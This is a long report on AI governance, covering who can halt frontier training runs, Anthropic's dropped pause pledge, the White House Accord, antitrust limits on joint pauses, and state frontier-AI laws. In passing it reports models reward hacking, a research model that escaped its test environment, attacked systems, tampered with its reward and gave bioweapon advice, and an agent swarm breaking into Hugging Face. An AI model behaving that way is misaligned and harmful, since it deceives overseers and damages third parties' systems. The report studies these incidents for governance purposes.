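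The company had already made larger changes to its training. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was finding ways to collect rewards without doing the task properly. In April it froze all changes to its main collection of reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put those back only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

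Anthropic tested what bad environments can do to a model by training one on 80 real environments that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. The researchers then put this model in simulations of the summer's incidents, using another AI system to simulate the computers it was attacking. The model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The model did not misbehave as much before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The result is good evidence that cheating in training can lead to worse behaviour, though Anthropic does not claim that such cheating was the only cause of the real incidents.

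A developer also has a selfish reason to pause. A model that cheats on its tasks is a bad product, and one that attacks strangers' computers brings lawsuits and regulators. A company can therefore stop for a few weeks to repair its training process without putting the public's interests ahead of its own. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says that neither company fully paused, and that each stopped the parts of its process it could not trust until it had precautions in place. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the same time.

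### Who can stop a run at OpenAI

Fairly junior people can stop a single run. OpenAI's monitoring system sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Halting a whole training programme requires someone more senior. OpenAI published its August announcement in the company's name and did not identify who had made the decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has the authority to order or end such a halt. The board can overrule or dismiss him, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, can replace the board.

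This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have challenged the change in court. They agreed not to object after OpenAI made commitments to them.

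Under the undertakings, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The Foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee oversees safety practices in development and deployment. It can require extra precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

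The undertakings mention halting a release but not halting training. Kolter's committee oversees development, so it could reasonably argue that stopping a dangerous training run is a precaution like any other. Altman could reply that the attorneys general specified how far the committee's power went. Kolter declined in late 2025 to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, so outsiders cannot judge how willing it is to use even its clearest power.

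The Foundation is also less independent of the company than it appears on the chart. When the new structure took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. Two directors could not outvote the others, though they could raise an alarm.

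The attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI broke its undertakings, so they are the only outsiders with a specific legal power over how OpenAI governs safety. But the undertakings concern who makes decisions, so a board that followed the proper procedure and then approved a reckless training run might not have broken any of them. The agreement also applies only to OpenAI.

Investors, by contrast, cannot vote the directors out. Microsoft held about 27% of the new company at the restructuring, slightly more than the Foundation, but had no say in choosing the board. Two years earlier it had been in a weaker formal position, yet in less than a week it had helped reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman.

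### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board had six members in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, four of them dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Nobody had the legal power to stop them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

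The directors gave the staff almost no explanation. Over the weekend, investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back, and Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

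By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed on. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their authority. But they could not make the dismissal last without people left to run the company.

The same review found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the speed of development, so it is an imperfect test of what would happen if a board ordered a halt to training. Directors who could point to a model that had attacked other companies would have a much better explanation than the directors of 2023 had. The staff may also have changed their minds, since many employees of frontier companies have signed the open letter on pacing.

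However, some of the people most likely to support such a board have left OpenAI. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, were among several safety leaders who had recently departed by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Employees also still own shares, which would lose value in a long halt. A board could probably enforce a pause that Altman wanted or could tolerate. If he opposed it and a rival offered his staff jobs and computing power, the directors could easily lose again.

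### Anthropic's board and its trustees

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, can order a pause, and its board can dismiss him. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, has the right to choose a majority of the board. Anthropic phased this right in, starting with one director. The trustees choose their own successors. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic without getting a seat on the board.

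The trustees cannot order anyone to stop a training run. They would have to find and appoint directors willing to vote for a halt, which might take longer than the run itself. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic describes this as a failsafe in case the experiment goes wrong, and it is a sensible precaution against incompetent trustees. But it would also let the investors and founders remove trustees who were doing what Anthropic set up the Trust to do.

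No public dispute has yet tested the arrangement. The directors who dismissed Altman had more direct power than Anthropic's trustees do, and OpenAI's staff and main investor still defeated them. Anthropic's staff might be more sympathetic to the trustees, since some senior leaders and many employees signed the letter on pacing. But they might also side with Amodei and the other founders, since many of them joined the company to work for those founders.

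### Founders who control the votes

The founders of the other three American frontier developers are not accountable to any non-profit or trust. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, because their shares carry ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone. They gave up their executive posts in 2019, and Sundar Pichai runs the company, but by voting together they could replace the board and, through it, Pichai.

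Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and holds about 61% of its votes. Elon Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026. He was widely reported to hold roughly 79% of SpaceX's votes before the merger. Either man could halt his company's training immediately. Other shareholders could sue him for wasting their money, but American courts seldom second-guess a business decision made in good faith.

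Concentrated control makes a pause much easier to order. A campaigner would have to persuade only one person at Meta, but a chief executive, a board and several hundred researchers at OpenAI. Alphabet and Meta can also afford a pause better than OpenAI or Anthropic, because most of their revenue comes from advertising. But the founder who ordered a pause could end it the next day, and no one else in the company would have the votes to keep it going.

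### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company might try to deal with this problem by promising in advance to stop. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities got ahead of its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge in version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

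Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped to improve its safety measures while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This argument has some force, because a pause by Anthropic alone would not slow the 11 other developers, and Anthropic would lose much of its influence over them. But every developer can use the same argument. If each waits for a comfortable lead before it will consider stopping, at most one can ever qualify, and stopping would require it to give up that lead.

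Version 3 replaces the old pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic says that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but that they are not hard commitments. If its models become able to automate AI research to a specified degree, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals on the list. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. These reports may help a regulator or a journalist notice a problem, but they don't give either of them the power to stop a training run.

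The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones. Under an earlier version, the board approved changes after consulting the Trust, but the trustees had no veto. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was already rewriting that framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It wanted to extend its safeguards across all of training, which would probably make the framework stricter, but the company could just as freely loosen it.

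Anthropic paused part of its training six months after dropping its unconditional pledge, which suggests that the wording of the policy matters less than the circumstances. The incidents were public and embarrassing, the repairs took weeks, and OpenAI was pausing at the same time. A pledge would matter more if the danger were less obvious and the necessary pause much longer, because managers would have stronger reasons to keep training. Anthropic is no longer bound by an unconditional promise in those cases.

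### What a longer pause would cost

OpenAI says that tightening its security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden is permanent. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity they watch. RL requires a lot of inference because the model generates many attempts at every task. If 50,000 GPUs are generating attempts, the monitors need the equivalent of about 10,000 more. A competitor without monitoring could use those 10,000 to make its model more capable.

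OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to release GPT-6.1 in October. At that rate, a two-week halt would take up perhaps half the time between models. A company can absorb this, particularly if its existing products still earn money. A six-month halt would leave it selling an old model against several generations of newer ones, and business customers who had switched to a competitor might not come back.

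Investors would also notice a pause. Frontier developers spend far ahead of their income, so they depend on investors who expect future models to earn much more than current ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both reportedly began preparing for public share offerings in late 2025. A company selling shares to the public must disclose serious risks to its business, and an open-ended halt to its main research programme would be hard to disclose without lowering the share price. Employees waiting to sell their own shares would have a direct interest in ending the halt.

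Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, questioned whether even a modest security measure, cutting AI data centres off from the internet, was worth the burden to a company that adopted it alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). He argued that it would practically require moving research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or wherever else they were. OpenAI found a less burdensome method. It stored a large indexed collection of web pages and let its models use the copies. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced this change. Companies can evidently adopt similar precautions without a formal agreement when the burden is small enough.

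Toner, who lost her seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, called the company's August pause a positive sign. She says pacing means that developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. Axios cautioned that nothing guarantees they will take enough time, and that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last. Anthropic says that pacing the whole field requires coordination between government and industry that outsiders can verify. In September Amodei published an essay asking for that coordination, and Altman endorsed the call to slow down.

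## Companies together: pledges, antitrust law and the White House Accord

Employees of the frontier companies had asked for coordination six weeks before Amodei did. On 28 July, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the open letter on pacing, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

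The next day Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. The letter was a request to Washington, so endorsing it was easy and did not prevent a company from starting a larger training run.

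### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was a July incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

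Amodei did not ask for a halt to training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, and he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
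3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, evaluators invited in by a company are not backed by a regulator that can order the company to change its practices.

### What the other leaders promised

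Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would restrict only their release. Alberto's essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, but it credits only Altman with a matching commitment.

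Zuckerberg has called on every developer, including Meta, to use the "vast majority" of its compute to serve people and customers rather than to pursue recursive self-improvement. His proposal resembles the AI Futures Project's proposal to regulate how companies divide their compute, but it specifies no percentage and provides no one to check compliance. A company with a million GPUs might take "vast majority" to mean 70%, which leaves 300,000 for other work, or 95%, which leaves 50,000.

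The source for Zuckerberg's position is Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who was defending the company's record at the time. On 22 November Wang had published an essay warning that people could hardly keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as inevitable, and urged the industry to leave its "default path", as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports.

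Wang did not specify what the industry should change, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026). But a few hours earlier, Pachocki had proposed common limits on development that would depend on how well researchers could understand and supervise their models. Musk spent part of the same day promoting SpaceX's plans for superintelligence, according to Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026).

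Only the promise of evaluators has led to much action so far. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile commentary, says Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. At that price, Accenture would earn $200 million a year from Anthropic, which would give it a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has also announced at least some form of embedded evaluation.

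OpenAI has also suggested using the perplexity of its base models to measure progress for pacing. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Competitors could in principle agree on how fast perplexity may fall. But a base model has not yet gone through later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, so a company could respect the limit and still make large gains in those stages.

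### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai signed for their companies, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that the others use. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

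The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats. It will also ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
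2. It will give an internal team the authority to check that these controls work and to fix what doesn't.
3. It will have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. It will appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company deals with any problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Unlike the June letter to Anthropic, the promises apply to both training and release. But a company could keep all four while training larger models as fast as it liked, because the text doesn't limit capabilities, compute or speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

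Each company chooses its own auditor. The accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The board committees may not be very independent either. OpenAI already has Kolter's committee, but the founders of Meta and SpaceX have enough votes to replace any director who opposes them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". No statute supports it, and the text contains no penalty for breaking it, so no official could take a company to court simply for failing to hire an auditor. Laws against deception come closest to enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers by breaking a public promise, as it has often done over privacy policies. Investors in Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November, might sue if the company made false statements about its audits.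 Both routes depend on deception, so a company could avoid them by announcing that it was leaving the accord.

At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committees review compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Journalists will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but the public will learn little from that unless the auditors publish their findings.

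### Why a joint pause might be illegal

Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle is section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law that prohibits any "contract, combination... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade".

An antitrust violation requires an agreement between separate companies. Anthropic broke no antitrust law by pausing its own training in the summer, and OpenAI could lawfully have paused just because it saw Anthropic do so. The risk begins when one company assures another that it will slow down if the other does, and that assurance can be public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with financial analysts to signal to the company's only competitor how they could end a price war. A chief executive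 who posts that he will pause if his competitors do is taking a similar risk, although his offer concerns output rather than prices.

Judges treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", meaning they will not consider any justification. Agreements to fix prices or restrict output usually belong in this category. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to train any larger models for a year. Their customers would wait longer for better products. The companies would save billions of dollars on training and could keep selling their old models without fear that the others would overtake them. Courts are reluctant to rely on good intentions because companies with no interest in safety might want the same deal.

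In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled within the year, so no court ruled on whether the arrangement was illegal. The carmakers were accused of delaying a technology that protected the public, while AI companies that agreed to slow down would be delaying one that might endanger it. That difference might persuade a judge, but it does not fit easily into the antitrust test.

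Judges apply that test, called the rule of reason, to agreements they do not condemn outright, and weigh each agreement's effects on competition. The challenger has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, and the challenger can then argue that a less restrictive arrangement would have produced the same benefit. Public safety has no obvious place in this exchange. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was dangerous.

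Executives can in theory go to prison for up to ten years for breaking antitrust law, but prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for secret price-fixing and similar schemes. A pause that companies announced openly would more likely lead to civil lawsuits. Customers who win such a suit can collect three times their losses, and a sympathetic administration cannot stop them from suing.

### What companies can lawfully do together

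Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation this allows. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation*, accepts that a joint refusal to make certain products would usually be illegal per se. But the Supreme Court has sometimes judged a profession's rules under the more lenient rule of reason, and he thinks this could allow standards that AI professionals set for themselves. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that when one developer finds a dangerous capability, the others should also pause related work. They consider the scheme promising but list antitrust law among the main obstacles.

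Their paper describes several versions of the scheme. In the mildest, each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. In another, the developers agree in advance on when they will all pause, which would be much more effective but also much riskier legally. The same trade-off applies to Amodei's second step. Common safety standards are fairly safe for the companies, because courts generally accept industry standards that come from a fair process and rest on technical merit. An agreed limit on the rate of progress looks much more like a restriction of output.

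On this view the companies' work under the accord so far is probably lawful, since shared standards for auditors leave each company free to decide how fast to train. Thezvi, in *AI #188*, says the accord gave the companies the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. The accord probably makes them less afraid of federal prosecutors, but Trump's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because some officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to support petrol prices. Congress had set out a procedure for getting immunity, and the companies had not followed it.

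For more protection, the companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter would not stop private lawsuits. A 1984 law, since extended, protects some joint research and standard-setting, chiefly by ensuring that courts apply the rule of reason. It would do little to protect a pause because it generally does not cover agreements that restrict the partners' research outside their joint project.

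Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, if the president finds a potential direct threat to national defence, officials can bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement. A company that follows the agreement has a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid pandemic. Unlike most of the Act, section 708 does not lapse if Congress fails to renew it. Trump could therefore try it for a joint slowdown, but companies could refuse to join, and his officials would have to explain how building less AI contributed to national defence.

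Congress could remove the antitrust risk in two ways. It could exempt agreements on pacing from the Sherman Act, which would let willing companies make a deal but would not force anyone to join. It could also impose a binding limit on training, either directly or through an agency, which would cover unwilling companies too. Companies that obey a government rule have not made an agreement with each other. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 1986, when it found that landlords who complied with a rent ceiling in Berkeley, California, had not conspired to fix rents. A presidential order could have the same effect as a statute, but it is doubtful that the president has the legal authority to limit training.

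The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. News reports described the subject as AI safety, but the commission also polices anticompetitive agreements. Companies that expect to hand over internal messages have another reason to have lawyers present when they discuss slowing down. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so his agency may investigate companies for discussions that the White House encouraged.

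### Whether a handful of chief executives could settle it

Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier, and that China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. On that view, if the legal obstacle were removed, Amodei and Altman could largely secure a joint pause by agreeing to it between themselves.

They would have less control than this suggests, because Google's best model leads the blind ranking by users, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all have the money to keep training. Even if those three joined, the agreement would leave out all seven Chinese developers on the list of twelve. AI Futures Project estimates that the Chinese developers would catch up in about a year if the Americans stopped. Amodei's second step does not cover them, because it applies only to companies in democratic countries. Microsoft and Amazon would also be outside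 the agreement, and they own some of the world's largest data centres and could support a new competitor.

A company that broke the agreement while the others kept to it could have clearly the best model on the market within a few months, given that OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra in September to GPT-6.2 in November. It would then start to attract the others' customers and researchers. Musk seems the most likely to do this, since he has already said that research won't slow, and nobody at SpaceX can outvote him.

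The companies would also have trouble proving that they were keeping their word. Embedded evaluators could report a forbidden training run at Anthropic or OpenAI if the evaluators' contracts allowed it. The auditors required by the accord will check whether safety controls work, so a company that trained faster than it had agreed could easily pass.

Newly public companies are under particular pressure not to pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, shareholders who bought because of that potential market will expect him to pursue it. At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would keep to its safety principles despite commercial pressure, but a long joint pause would be a far harder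 test of that promise than the summer's pauses.

### Asking the government to act

Amodei does not think the companies can pace development alone either. His September essay calls regulation the most effective way to do it because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Companies also face much less legal risk when they ask for a law together than when they make a private deal. Since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against the trucking industry, the Supreme Court has held that joint lobbying does not violate the Sherman Act, even if its purpose is to hurt competitors.

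Critics on the left and right see that freedom as part of the problem. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies while established ones could easily afford it. A $200 million annual bill for evaluators would put most start-ups out of business. But a start-up that can pay for a frontier training run already spends far more than most, and a rule with a high enough compute threshold would exempt the rest. The critics are right to watch the lobbyists, because whether the threshold stays high depends on who writes the rule.

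A public request from industry leaders still makes it easier for a government to act. Officials who want limits usually have to overcome warnings that the rules are unworkable and will ruin an important industry. Those warnings are harder to believe when the chief executives of two leading companies have asked for limits. The accord also acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its measures into law.

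The results so far are modest. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The accord he signed soon afterwards contained only a weaker form of Amodei's first step and part of his second. The companies promised to work on common safety standards but accepted no limit on the rate of progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

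Members of Congress have reason to compare such essays with what the companies' lobbyists bring them. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. According to thezvi's *AI #191*, it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a similar proposal.

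## US legislatures: state laws and stalled federal bills

Congress has clearer authority than anyone else in the country to limit how companies train their models, but by early December 2026 it had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI, and the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier safety.

### What the state laws require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) follow it closely. All three cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and put most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

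A developer of that size must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it looks for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its model weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone build a biological weapon, for example, or escape its developer's control. New York and California require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

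The developer must also publish a report on each new model at release, tell the state about serious incidents, and regularly send officials a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, fines and audits. For California, the law firm ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadlines and the fine, and Morrison Foerster (2025) names the official who enforces the law.

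| Law | Main duties start | Deadline for reporting an incident | Yearly outside audit | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days (24 hours in urgent cases) | No | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours (24 in urgent cases) | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
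| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | 72 hours (24 in urgent cases) | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general |

Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements, including that it follow its own framework. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company cannot make the fee depend on the findings. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

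Two California laws of September 2026 are meant to establish who is qualified to audit AI developers. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. From 1 January 2029, unregistered auditors can't sell audits of compliance with California law. SB 813 lets the state give a further credential to "independent verification organisations" that apply. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce the company's liability if its AI causes harm.

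### Why none of them can stop a training run

An attorney general who thinks a developer has broken one of the three frontier laws can sue for a fine, but the fines are tiny for companies of this size. If Anthropic really is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluators, a $3 million fine would equal about five and a half days of that spending.

The laws do give a company's promises some legal force, because a company breaks the law if it ignores its own framework. If Anthropic put its old pledge to pause into its framework and then kept training when the pledge required it to stop, the attorney general could take it to court. But a company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The statutes require it to describe how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally, but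 not to name a point at which it would stop training.

Illinois and New York come closest to requiring a licence to train frontier models. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It doesn't cover the model's dangers, so the requirement doesn't restrict which models a company can train. In Illinois, where the requirement starts on 1 January 2027, a company that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

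Legislators in California and New York had passed stronger bills, but their governors vetoed or weakened them. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to build in a way to completely shut down a very large model before they began training it. Newsom vetoed it, saying that it imposed stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million.

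Newsom has since moved partway back towards stricter rules. On 18 September 2026 he issued an executive order that brought forward some deadlines in the audit laws and asked experts how to strengthen the state's rules. Mondaq says the order raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and creating an AI "kill switch" that the government would verify. A kill switch could affect training if officials had the authority to use it. For now it is only an idea, and Newsom's successor, who takes office in January, can drop it.

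### How a state reaches companies elsewhere

The RAISE Act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that this covers a San Francisco developer that trains in Texas once it makes its model available to New Yorkers. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Few companies would give up that many customers to avoid publishing a safety plan, and writing a different plan for each state would make little sense.

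A state's control over access to its customers gives it much more leverage over the release of models than over their training. If Illinois prohibited large training runs within its borders, developers would use data centres in other states. Illinois could instead ban the sale of any model that a company had trained too fast, wherever it was trained, but the company might then keep the model for internal research or sell it everywhere except Illinois. Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, warned that some services may leave states where compliance becomes too difficult, though he was thinking mainly of small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California has extra leverage because so many of the researchers live there, and they are harder to move than a training run.

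A ban on sales would also face a constitutional objection. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, and courts infer that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily. Courts still leave states considerable freedom to regulate sales. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere. But four of the nine justices would have let the pork producers continue arguing that the burden was excessive. An AI developer would have a stronger case than the pork producers, because it cannot easily train one frontier model for California and another for everyone else.

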